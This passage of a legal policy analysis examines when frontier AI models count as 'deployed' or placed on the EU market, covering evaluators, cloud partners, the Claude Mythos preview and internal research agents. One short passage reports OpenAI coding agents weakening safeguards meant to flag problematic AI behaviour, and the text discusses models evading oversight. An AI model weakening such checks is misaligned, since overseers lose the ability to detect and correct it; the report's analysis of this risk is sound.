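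### When an evaluation label hides other use

A developer that wants to give a partner early access without a public report could call the arrangement an evaluation. Suppose a biotechnology company signs a contract to test M's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, spends one week on tests and then spends eleven weeks designing drugs. This is deployment, even under a contract for evaluation, but the state would have to discover it before it could act. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either state's law. They also criticise rules that don't clearly separate exempt research from operational use, because companies can use the ambiguity to avoid obligations.

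Treating every outside evaluation as deployment would close the loophole, but a developer would then have to announce an unfinished model, which it might never release, before the evaluators had produced the findings that its report should summarise. State law does not require outside tests, so many developers would probably rely on their own staff instead. The public would then lose independent scrutiny at the stage when it knows least about the model.

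A narrower remedy would be to require developers to tell the regulator, in confidence, who has evaluation access and for how long. New York's office might be able to require this through its power to consider additional reporting. This disclosure would give investigators a list of people to question without exposing an unreleased model.

Lawmakers could also limit the exclusion to independent evaluators. The code defines these as evaluators that do not depend on the provider financially, operationally or for management, and that reach their conclusions free from its control. The American exclusion has no such condition, so an investor or a business partner can qualify. An independence rule would exclude some useful testers, such as a specialist firm that earns most of its income from one developer. It also might not exclude the biotechnology company, which may be independent and still spend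 eleven weeks designing drugs. The confidential list is therefore the better remedy, although neither would settle how to treat customers who test a preview before buying.

### Auditors and verifiers under the FRONTIER bill

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require outside scrutiny of large developers. M's developer is "very large", so it would need both a yearly auditor and an independent verification organisation, a body the government licenses to judge whether safeguards are adequate.

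| | Yearly auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Large developers | Very large developers |
| What it examines | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, including for internal use |
| How often it reports | Every year | At least every six months, and within seven days of finding that certain earlier conclusions no longer hold |
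| Access | Records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the audit | Much the same, on request |
| Limits the developer may set | On-site review, confidentiality, and restrictions on copying and note-taking | Reasonable protocols "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| First recipient of the report | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

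Most of this access would not be deployment, because a person who reads test logs or interviews engineers has no access to M itself. An auditor who runs M to check a filter does have access, and her main purpose is arguably to evaluate the company's compliance rather than the model. A court is still unlikely to treat her access as deployment, because obeying the bill's audit rule would then trigger its separate duty to publish a transparency report.

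The same objection could arise under New York's RAISE Act if it remained in force alongside the bill. The original act had an exception for legal compliance that would have resolved the objection. The amended version has no such exception, so the developer would have to show that checking the filter counts as evaluating M.

An auditor or verifier's right to run M is less certain. The bill's access rules mention "systems" but not models or weights, while its section on state laws mentions requirements to give assessors access to "an AI model, model weights, training data, source code". A developer could argue that the drafters would have named models in the access rules if they had meant to include them. The verifier could reply that M is part of the developer's systems, and that access extends to all other information reasonably necessary for the work. Applicants for a licence must also submit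 the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, many of which would be useless without the model. The verifier has the better argument, but adding a phrase to the revised bill would remove the doubt.

The July text does not expressly give government staff the right to run a model themselves, so CAISI's access would still depend on agreements. In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model to conduct its own evaluation. The American bill would instead let the Under Secretary order an additional assessment from a licensed verifier, for example after a serious incident. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

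## Cloud partners and limited previews

Most AI developers rent at least some of the computers they use. At the fifth stage of model M's release, a cloud company stores M's weights and runs them on its servers, so another company physically holds a model the developer may not have announced. A cloud company can also sell access to M to its own customers, or hold a licence to use M for its own work. Some companies do all three for the same developer, and the legal answer differs for each role.

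### The cloud company as host

The developer uploads M's weights to storage it rents. When an employee of the developer sends M a request, software loads a copy of the weights into the memory of the cloud company's chips, which compute the answer. The storage service usually keeps spare copies in case a disk fails. Developers can encrypt the stored files and control who logs in to the servers, but an administrator at the cloud company may still be able to read the weights while the chips are using them. Some newer hardware encrypts that memory too.

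The host can therefore copy M, and its machines do so constantly. Copying is one of the four purposes in the American definitions of "deploy", and an independent cloud company is plainly a third party. The developer has deployed M if it gave the host the weights for copying, but it probably did not, because its purpose was to run M for its own staff. Similarly, a publisher that stores unsold books in a warehouse does not supply them for copying, even though the warehouse could photocopy them. The host's spare copies of M are part of the storage service, and it has no right to use them for anything else.

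The rest of SB 53 supports this reading. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text in a database of AI laws, the definition of catastrophic risk lists "storage" separately from deployment. Large developers must also explain how they protect "unreleased" weights from external parties, so the drafters assumed that a model could stay unreleased while outsiders were close enough to its weights to be a danger. Under this reading, "copying" would still cover something that "use" does not, as the state could argue it must. For example, it would cover a developer giving the weights to a public repository that distributes them without running them.

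During training, the development-or-evaluation exclusion gives the developer a second defence, because the host holds the weights so that the developer can build M. That defence weakens once M is finished and staff use it for ordinary work, even if the servers and the contract stay the same. If a court rejected the argument about purpose, a developer with rented servers would count as deploying M once its accountants started using it, while a developer with its own data centre would not.

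The answer changes if the host may run M for its own benefit. Suppose the host's engineers run M to make it answer faster on their chips. They are doing this for the developer, which can argue that its purpose has not changed. But if they keep M afterwards to help design their next chip, they are using it in their own business, and the developer has deployed it.

Hosting raises a different difficulty under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, where the test is whether the developer provides access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". The host possesses the weights, but the developer still controls who uses them. It is more sensible to read "custody" as control here, because otherwise developers that train on rented computers might count as deploying their models before training ends.

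In New York, the server's location matters even though hosting probably isn't deployment. The New York State Legislature's amended act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. This is broader than the description in Davis Wright Tremaine's law-firm briefing, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which says the law applies to developers that make their models available in New York. A cloud company that moved M to a data centre near Buffalo could bring M under the law even if all its users were in California.

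The host itself should have no duties under the act. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only host, license or use other developers' models are not frontier developers. However, the act contains a badly drafted sentence. Large frontier developers must file an ownership statement, but the penalty provision covers "any person" that operates a "large frontier model" without the required statement. The act does not define "large frontier model". A host literally operates M, but it could argue that the act never required it to file a statement, and a court would probably agree. The FRONTIER bill avoids the problem by penalising only large frontier developers.

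In European law, hosting M on a rented server in Frankfurt, with no outside users, does not seem to place it on the market. Under the Blue Guide, transferring possession of a product can place it on the market, and the host arguably receives possession of M. But the developer must also supply M for distribution or use, and the host is providing a service to the developer rather than acquiring M. The hosted model resembles goods in a manufacturer's own stocks, which the guide does not treat as on the market while nobody is being supplied with them.

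That comparison becomes weaker as the launch approaches. Some online sellers outside the EU send goods to a warehouse company in the Union so that orders arrive quickly. The European Commission considers those goods to be on the market once customs releases them, because they have entered the distribution chain. If M's developer loads the finished model onto Frankfurt servers to serve European customers the following week, the Commission could treat the model the same way. The developer would do better to complete its compliance work before loading the model than to rely on the argument that model weights differ from physical goods.

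### The cloud company as seller

Cloud companies run marketplaces that offer models from several developers. Once customers can use M there, its developer has deployed it under the American third-party test, because it made M available through an intermediary. The developer is responsible for the transparency report even if the cloud company signs up the customers, bills them and decides who gets access first.

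Deployment may begin earlier, when the cloud company prepares M for sale. Its engineers connect M to their billing, logging and security software, and "combination with other software" is one of the four purposes. The exclusion covers only developing or evaluating the model, and these engineers are mainly testing the platform, although the developer could argue that checking whether M answers correctly there counts as evaluation. A cautious developer would publish its report when the cloud company's engineers get access, or have its own staff do the integration on rented servers.

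The European rule on timing is clearer. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer's first supply of a product to a distributor always counts as placing it on the market. Supplying the finished M to a cloud company for resale in the Union therefore probably places M on the market, even if no customer has logged in. The European Commission also includes cloud services among the ways to place a model on the market.

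Under the guide, an online offer reaches the Union market if the seller directs it at users there, which authorities judge from signs such as the languages, payment options and delivery areas. It is not enough that Europeans can open the website. A cloud company that sells M only to American accounts and blocks European ones has a good argument that it has not offered M in the Union. If it accepts European customers and lets them choose an American data centre, it has still offered M in the Union, because the test depends on where the customers are and not on where the data centre is.

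### The cloud company as licensee

A licence gives a company permission to use a model, but the company still needs a copy or an account. This difference matters for OpenAI and Microsoft because Microsoft had three roles under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Azure kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's programming interface, and Microsoft kept intellectual-property rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

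Microsoft had separate rights to "research IP", meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems. Those rights would last through 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Research IP included "models intended for internal deployment or research only", so on paper Microsoft had some rights to models that OpenAI did not intend to release.

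It is hard to tell what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's internal models. The announcement adds that research IP "beyond that" does not include model weights, architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models, and that Microsoft keeps its rights to these. An internal model may fall entirely within research IP, weights included, with the exclusion applying to other models. Or Microsoft's longer-lasting rights may cover the weights of every model, and the research category may add only the methods behind them. Lockwood, who summarised the deal on his website, also found the distinction unclear. OpenAI did not announce whether or when Microsoft receives its internal models.

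Under California's definition, delivery probably decides whether a developer has deployed a model. If OpenAI still has to send the weights or open an account, the model is not yet available to Microsoft in the ordinary sense. The state has a better case for deployment if Microsoft can collect the model from a shared system whenever it likes, because OpenAI has nothing left to do. Once Microsoft has the model and uses it in its own products or research, OpenAI has deployed it, even if both companies call that use internal.

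The exclusion would apply only to joint work on that same model. The October terms also let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence on its own, with computing limits if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so. A Microsoft team that used an unreleased OpenAI model to build a Microsoft model would be developing a different model. Microsoft could not easily claim to be part of OpenAI either. It held roughly 27% of the company, which does not by itself amount to control, and even a controlling owner might be a third party.

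Under terms announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). New products still normally ship first on Azure. The announcement does not mention research IP, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft's rights to internal-only models have ended, continued or become part of the general licence.

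Long-term licences cover models that do not exist yet, a situation the Blue Guide addresses more clearly than American law does. Under the guide, an agreement made before a product is finished cannot place it on the market, and transferring intellectual-property rights does not make a product available. Signing a licence in 2025 therefore did not place a 2027 model on the Union market, but sending the finished weights to a licensee for use in the Union probably would.

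A licensee that changes the model may create a version that requires no new report from anyone. Suppose M's licensee fine-tunes it to be better at finding software flaws and sells the result. M's developer has not made that version available. In California, the licensee is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold, and fine-tuning usually takes far less. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For M, that is more than 10^26 operations.

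The table gives the most likely answers for M before its public release. The European column covers cases where the host's servers, the sellers' customers or the licensee's staff are in the EU.

| Role of the cloud company | Deployment under the American third-party test? | Placed on the Union market? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores and runs M for the developer's staff | Probably not | Probably not |
| Connects the finished M to its platform before selling it | Probably | Probably |
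| Sells access to its customers | Yes | Yes |
| Holds a licence but has no copy or account | Probably not | No |
| Uses M in its own business under a licence | Yes | Probably |

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best public example of a limited preview is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff first got an early version. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic decided against general release because attackers could also use the model to find flaws.

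Instead, Anthropic gave access to organisations that would use the model defensively. The eleven launch partners were three companies with large cloud businesses (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. They could use the model through Anthropic's own interface or the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those three companies both sold the preview and took part in it.

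The announcement linked to a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic restricts partners to "defensive cybersecurity purposes only" and notes that this was its first system card for a model it was not making generally available. The card describes a decision to "release the model to a small number of partners", but a footnote says a heading was changed because "the model has not been released". The statute uses the word "deploy", so neither description settles the legal question.

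On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reported that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join the programme. Later that summer, US export controls interrupted access. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report by the research organisation GovAI, records that the controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and Fable, a generally available model. By 6 October, Anthropic was moving Glasswing members into a verification programme that had three levels of access and included Mythos 5.1 among its models.

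#### Was the preview deployment?

Anthropic's announcement does not give the computing power used to train Mythos Preview. If training used more than 10^26 operations, giving the model to these partners almost certainly counted as deployment under California's law, which had been in force since January, because access for one outside company would have been enough and dozens could use the model.

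The exclusion applies only if the partners' main purpose was to develop or evaluate Mythos Preview. A Cisco engineer who has the model search Cisco's code for flaws is using it as a tool to evaluate the code. She could do the same work with any other model that was as good at it. By June, many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write fixes and check new software before release, which is even further from evaluating the model.

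The exclusion fits Anthropic's outside testers much better than its partners. According to its system card, which describes this evaluation separately from the partner programme, government organisations and other groups tested the model for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic did learn about its model from the partners and called the programme a "research preview", so a developer could argue that partners were helping it evaluate the model under real conditions. But developers learn something from almost every new product, so that argument would cover most launches.

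The published system card could serve as the transparency report. It covers several of the items California requires in such a report, including supported languages, form of output, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. So on the announcement date, Anthropic had a good answer to a claim that it had deployed the model without a report.

The weeks before the announcement are less clear. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had "already been using" the model for several weeks, so part of that period was not purely internal. If those partners were scanning their own software, deployment had begun and the report was due when they got access. If they were first finding out what the model could do, the exclusion may apply. Anthropic's account does not establish which they were doing, and a partner might have done one and then the other.

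Other tests would have given different deployment dates. Under the use test in the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, Anthropic would have deployed the model when its employees first used it for ordinary work. SB 1047's rule on making a model available covered commercial use, which includes a bank or chip company securing its products. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would count the partners' access as deployment if remote access is enough to meet its definition.

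#### Customers who try before they buy

M's sixth stage is harder to classify than Glasswing. Forty customers get M under confidentiality terms, and some of them only want to decide whether to buy it. Software companies call this an evaluation and often permit it under an evaluation licence. A customer is evaluating M in any ordinary sense if it runs M on 500 old support requests, compares the answers with its current model's, and throws the results away.

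SB 53 does not limit "evaluating" to tests for danger, which helps the developer. But a free month for every business in America would also let buyers judge the model, and if the exclusion covered all such trials, a developer could release a model widely without a report. A court could avoid this by looking at what each customer does with the model. The customer that runs M on the 500 old requests has a good claim to the exclusion, but one that has M answer new requests from real people is using it, even if it also measures M's performance.

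Real use by one third party is enough to make M deployed, even if the other 39 customers only run comparisons. Some of M's customers do real work with it, so the preview probably requires a public report. To keep a preview within the exclusion, the developer would have to supply test data or ban real use, and cut off customers that broke the rule.

### European access to Mythos

All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, but several employ engineers in Europe, so the model may still have reached the Union market. If Anthropic let a partner's team in Dublin or Munich use Mythos Preview, it supplied the model for use in the Union, and that supply could still be commercial even if access was free during the preview. Anthropic has not published where the partners' users are or named the countries of the 150 organisations it added in June. Those organisations are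 spread across more than 15 countries, so some could well be in the EU.

The system card names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of the company's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. This identifies who would owe the European duties, but it does not show that anyone in Europe had access to this model.

European public bodies had trouble getting access to Claude Mythos. Early on, Germany's federal cybersecurity office was in talks with Anthropic but could not test the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported in late May that European Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco to ask for access. A few days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported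 that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing. But on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had not yet led to access after the US export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

These requests are weak evidence of whether the Commission thought the model was already on the market, because it had no power to enforce the model duties until August and asking was its only practical option. If ENISA had received access, whether that placed the model on the Union market would have depended on how ENISA used it. Testing a finished model probably would not count, but using it to scan the EU's own software probably would.

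CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* considers a stricter case, in which Anthropic blocks European users entirely. It asks whether the Act would still apply if someone used the model to break into software in the Union, and suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research, testing and development before market placement. Whether the Act would apply is uncertain, but that question concerns its rule on the output of AI systems, which would not by itself trigger the duties for models. It is doubtful that the exclusion would cover Glasswing, because Anthropic's researchers were studying the model while the company's partners were using it to protect their products.

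Limiting access to a model can be a sensible safety measure, but it doesn't delay any legal duty. GGI, an alliance of professional firms, notes that European guidance on systemic risk recommends staged access and vetted users, much like those in the Mythos programme. The guidance treats these as ways to release a model more safely. Supplying the model to one vetted company in the Union can still place it on the market.

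### The FRONTIER bill's rule on confidential deployment

California and New York don't let developers postpone a transparency report. A developer may redact trade secrets or information whose disclosure could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must publish the rest when it deploys the model. It must also explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

The U.S. House bill's rule on delayed publication, which could cover government users, also applies to previews for private companies. The developer must have imposed confidentiality obligations for reasons of "security or national security", and the Under Secretary must receive the transparency report by the time the recipients get access. The developer does not need permission, and the July text does not require the Under Secretary to review the developer's reasons. State attorneys general can sign up under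 the bill to receive incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, but not postponed transparency reports. The ban on knowingly false statements would still apply to the version sent to the government.

"Security" must mean something broader than national security, or the bill would not need both terms. Protecting unpatched software from attackers is an obvious example, but keeping a launch date from competitors is not, even though a developer might call that corporate security. The confidentiality terms that M's forty customers signed would justify a delay only if the developer showed that it imposed them for security reasons.

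Mythos Preview shows both the use and the weakness of this rule. If the bill had been law, Anthropic could have sent its report to the government and given partners early access under confidentiality terms, so that the partners could start repairing software before attackers learned of the model. That would have removed the doubt about the weeks before 7 April. But the bill lets the report stay private until the model is deployed without confidentiality terms, so a public announcement would not have ended the delay. Anthropic could have announced the model, given it to 200 organisations under such terms and kept the report private for as long as the terms lasted. If a developer never plans to release a model generally, its report could stay private permanently.

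Anthropic's own practice suggests that long delays are often unnecessary. When it published the system card, it released only a cryptographic hash for many unrepaired flaws and promised the details after a repair. The hash is a short code that can later prove what Anthropic knew without revealing it. A developer can usually describe a model's risks without telling attackers which flaws to exploit. The revised bill could therefore keep the rule but add a time limit, such as 90 days, with extensions only if the Under Secretary agrees.

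The rule would also be of limited use if California's law remained in force alongside the bill, because a developer could postpone the federal report but would still have to publish the one California requires on the day the preview began.

### Demonstrations and services to the public

A developer can show M to outsiders without giving them access. If an employee types the prompts at a trade fair while visitors watch, nobody outside the company uses the model, so the event is not deployment under the American laws. If visitors type their own prompts, they use M, even if only briefly. The developer could argue that they are evaluating it, but that argument is weak when a visitor only asks M for a poem and leaves.

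Under an express rule in the Blue Guide, a product does not reach the market when its maker displays or operates it under controlled conditions at a trade fair, exhibition or demonstration. The European Commission expects the prototype to be safe and under complete supervision, for example with expert operators and limits on public contact. A visible sign must also tell visitors that nobody may place the product on the market or put it into service until it complies with the law. An employee who runs M on a stage in Berlin can meet these conditions, and a supervised booth where visitors type prompts might also meet them if staff can stop the session at any time.

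The forty customers cannot rely on this rule, because they use M in their own offices and choose their own tasks. The Glasswing partners could not rely on it either, because they ran the model on their own code for weeks. Vetting users and monitoring their requests gives a developer some control, but the guide's rule is meant for a prototype that its maker supervises throughout.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply at a later stage, when a service is offered to the public in mainland China. There is a good argument that a preview for a few selected companies falls outside them.

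## AI agents that do research inside the company

Unlike a preview or a reseller's contract, research agents normally don't give outsiders access to model M, because they work for the developer on its own projects. Their work is not deployment under the American third-party test, even though they may do more than any customer to shape the next model. Other rules apply to them, and those rules depend on how much the company uses its agents and what kind of research they do.

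### What research agents do now

A researcher gives a research agent a task, such as finding out why a training run has become unstable. The agent reads the code and logs, changes something, runs a test and reads the result. It repeats these steps until it finishes or gets stuck. It can work for hours without anyone reading the intermediate steps.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where they remain unreliable. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better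 agents may explain only part of the increase.

Success also depends on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

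Google DeepMind described slower change in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two companies measure different things, so their figures do not show which relies more on agents.

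### Why an agent is not a third party

California, New York and the FRONTIER bill all define deployment by whether a third party gets access to the model. An AI agent cannot be a third party because it has no legal personality, meaning it cannot hold rights, sign a contract or owe a duty. When an agent built on the developer's model starts an experiment, the developer is running its own model on machines it owns or rents. It would also be odd to say that the developer had made the model available to the agent, since the agent consists of the model and some tools.

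Neither the number of agents nor their autonomy affects whether M has been deployed. M's developer could run 50,000 agents for a year without deploying M, but giving one customer an account would count as deployment. California's law addresses autonomy separately, in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers certain serious harms that a model causes without meaningful human oversight. The legislature therefore treated an autonomous model as a source of risk for which the developer is responsible, not as an outsider receiving access.

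The answer can change if another company supplies the agent. Suppose M's developer buys a coding agent from a vendor and lets it send requests to M. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor can read or keep M's outputs, the vendor arguably has access to M. The development-or-evaluation exclusion would apply if the agent mainly tested M, but probably not if it used M to write product code. If the vendor's software runs entirely on the developer's machines and sends nothing back to the vendor, it is just a tool the developer uses.

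Agents also make research services harder to classify. A developer whose staff run M on a client's data can argue that the client has no access, because the client cannot operate the model. That argument is much weaker if the client types a research brief into a form and an agent starts work on it. The client then decides what goes into M and receives what comes out, much as a chatbot customer does. The developer's case would be stronger if an employee rewrote each brief, but not if the employee merely approved every brief without reading it.

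Under the use tests that California and New York abandoned, most research by agents would have counted as deployment or a similarly regulated act. But both texts made an exception for training the model itself. That exception would have covered agents that improved the fine-tuning of the model they ran on, even though such self-improvement is one of the main reasons people worry about research agents. It would not have covered agents that built a separate successor.

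The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not treat internal research as deployment, because the model stays in the developer's custody. The bill separately imposes a duty to join the federal testing programme. Kwon and Casper point out that a company that develops a model above the threshold purely to automate its own research would arguably have to join, if that research counts as use "in interstate or foreign commerce". Engineers in California who direct agents on servers in Oregon send instructions and results across a state line every day, so the government could reasonably argue that their research counts. A company with its staff and servers in one state would have a better defence.

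The table gives the most likely answers for agents built on M, assuming the successor is a separate model. As before, "yes" under SB 1047 means that the activity is one of the two acts the bill regulated.

| Work by the agents | Third-party test (California, New York, FRONTIER bill) | Use test (SB 1047) | Use test (RAISE Act, June 2025) | Custody test (Hawley–Blumenthal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve M's own fine-tuning | No | No | No | No |
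| Write training code for M's successor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write code for the company's paid service | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carry out research that a client instructs directly | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, if remote access counts |

### "Use it extensively internally"

In both states, a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that neither statute defines "extensively". They ask whether the word refers to how long or how much the company uses the model, how deeply it has built the model into its systems, or how far it relies on the results.

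They also overstate the importance of "extensively" by describing extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. A developer's framework must separately cover catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight, however little the company uses the model. The periodic summaries to the state do not depend on extensive use either. "Extensively" mainly determines when the review has to take place. A developer may let a small team try out agents first, but it should review the risks before expanding their use.

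Models getting around oversight is already a practical risk. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

#### What the word could measure

In ordinary English, using something extensively means using it widely or a great deal. The number of staff with access is the easiest measure to check, and 3,000 accounts would be extensive use on any sensible reading. But use can be extensive even when few staff have access, because five engineers can direct thousands of agents.

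Computing power is a better measure of AI agents' research inside a company than the company's description of its activities. Kwon and Casper suggest a threshold based on cumulative inference compute, the total computing a model uses while running rather than in training. They think companies would find this harder to manipulate, though they accept that it may not track risk.

EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Counting accounts would miss this difference. But OpenAI said that spending can rise when researchers switch to more expensive models or the software around the agents changes, so higher spending does not always mean that agents are doing more research.

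Autonomy is more closely related to danger, since people are less likely to catch a mistake or sabotage by an agent that works alone, but it fits the word "extensively" less well. An agent that spends a week on one experiment is highly autonomous, yet a company with only one such agent hardly uses it extensively. A court could still consider autonomy in a borderline case, because the framework has to address oversight.

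The share of research that agents do would show how much the company depends on them, but it is hard to define. At Google DeepMind, AI could write most of the production code while people remained involved in nearly nine out of ten changes. A developer with such records could report extensive use by counting the lines that agents wrote, or limited use by counting only the changes that agents made alone.

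A court would probably accept either many users or heavy use of computing power as extensive use, because the ordinary meaning of "extensive" covers both. Suppose only 40 of the developer's 4,000 employees (1%) direct agents built on M, but those agents take up a fifth of the company's computing power. It would be hard to deny that the company uses M extensively.

#### What companies have published

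The companies' own safety policies set thresholds for AI research capabilities, and Pistillo quotes several. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for models able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". Google's 2025 policy included a higher one, for models that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. OpenAI's policy covered models that could accelerate AI research, including by increasing their own capability.

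These thresholds measure what a model can do, not how much the company uses it, so none of them defines extensive use. A model that passes none of them could still run on half the company's computers. Meta's definition of internal use doesn't measure the amount of use either, because it depends on who has access.

The stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) are more helpful. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. Once staff use a model more widely inside the company, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. A developer could conduct the statutory review when a model moves from the sandbox to wider use. But if agents already help to build the next product, the developer should not postpone their review by calling the work "research".

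The statute is also worded as if a developer decides at some point to use a model extensively, whereas internal use often grows gradually. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, describes provisional internal use during late training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". A developer whose use grew this way would have only a weak argument that it never made such a decision and so no review was due. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to that decision, and the requirement would be pointless if the decision never arose under that approach.

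A developer can avoid the dispute by setting a threshold in advance. Its framework could require a review before agents built on a new model use more than 5% of the company's research computing in any week. The threshold would bind the developer like any other promise in its framework. New York's office might also be able to set one threshold for all developers by rule.

### Agents that build a product for the European market

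The European Commission's guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the process it is used for is essential to a product or service for third parties. Suppose engineers in Dublin direct agents built on an unreleased model, M. Some agents write the code that runs the company's current chatbot for paying users. Others monitor the training of M's successor, and a third group tests ideas that might never lead to a product.

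The chatbot is the easiest case for the Commission. Customers cannot use it unless the code works, so writing and maintaining that code is essential to the service.

The case of agents that train the successor is less clear. The Commission could call training essential to the product because nobody can sell an untrained model. The developer could reply that no product exists yet and that it may abandon the successor. That reply weakens as the launch approaches, and it fails if the agents keep fine-tuning the successor after release. The developer has a much stronger argument than the Commission when the agents test speculative ideas.

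There is also some doubt about what has to be essential. Recital 97 applies the word to the internal process, not to the model's part in it. On a literal reading, training is essential whoever does it, so it makes no difference that people could do the agents' work. The developer would prefer the test to be whether the company could manage without M.

The literal reading favours the Commission but is very broad. An agent that only corrected spelling in the comments of the training code would be taking part in an essential process. A court might therefore require a substantial contribution, and the developer's own measurements could then be used against the developer. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, according to EconoTimes. The question was hypothetical, but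 a company with such answers would struggle to argue that its agents contribute little.

Even if the process is not essential, the recital's sentence on systemic risk may deny M the exemption.

The developer's best defence is the exclusion in Article 3(63) for models used in research, development or prototyping before market placement. An agent that runs experiments fits the literal wording. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as covering only research on a model, but Article 3(63) could also cover research done with one. If agents built on M also maintained the chatbot, the defence would not cover M, at least if a court applied recital 97's "sole purpose" condition.

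The Commission could answer with recital 25, which explains the Act's research exemptions. Under it, any AI system that may be used to conduct research, apart from systems made only for scientific research, "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation". That sentence covers the agent, which is a system, but does not mention the model inside it, so the developer could accept that the agent is covered and still deny that it owes the duties for M. This may be the strongest argument against applying the model duties to research agents, though accepting it would leave a model outside those duties for as long as the company used it only to build other models.

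Agents also complicate the Act's territorial limit. The natural way to decide whether an assistant is used "in the Union" is to look at where the employees using it are. But an agent may run for days in a Frankfurt data centre on instructions from San Francisco. If nobody in Europe directs it or reads its results, the developer can fairly argue that it uses the agent in California. The Commission could reply that the agent does its work in Frankfurt, which is a more convincing argument for an agent than for a chatbot that only responds to prompts.

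### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if a provider has "specifically developed" them and put them into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. This exemption still applies after the company starts using the system, whereas the Article 2(8) exclusion covers only research and testing done before then.

M cannot meet these conditions because its developer built it for sale. Pistillo reads "specifically" and "sole" to mean that a provider must build the system for scientific research and use it for nothing else. Recital 109 is broader because it refers to people who "develop or use" models for scientific research, so using an ordinary model for that purpose might be enough. Pistillo rejects this reading because a recital cannot override an article.

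An agent built on M could qualify for the exemption even if M does not, for example if the developer creates it solely to study how neural networks store information. Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, and Pistillo thinks this might exempt a purpose-built system that contains a general-purpose model, though he leaves the question open. If it does, the developer could then argue that putting the agent into service does not place M on the market under the integration rule. But that rule would apply if M also powered agents for ordinary product work.

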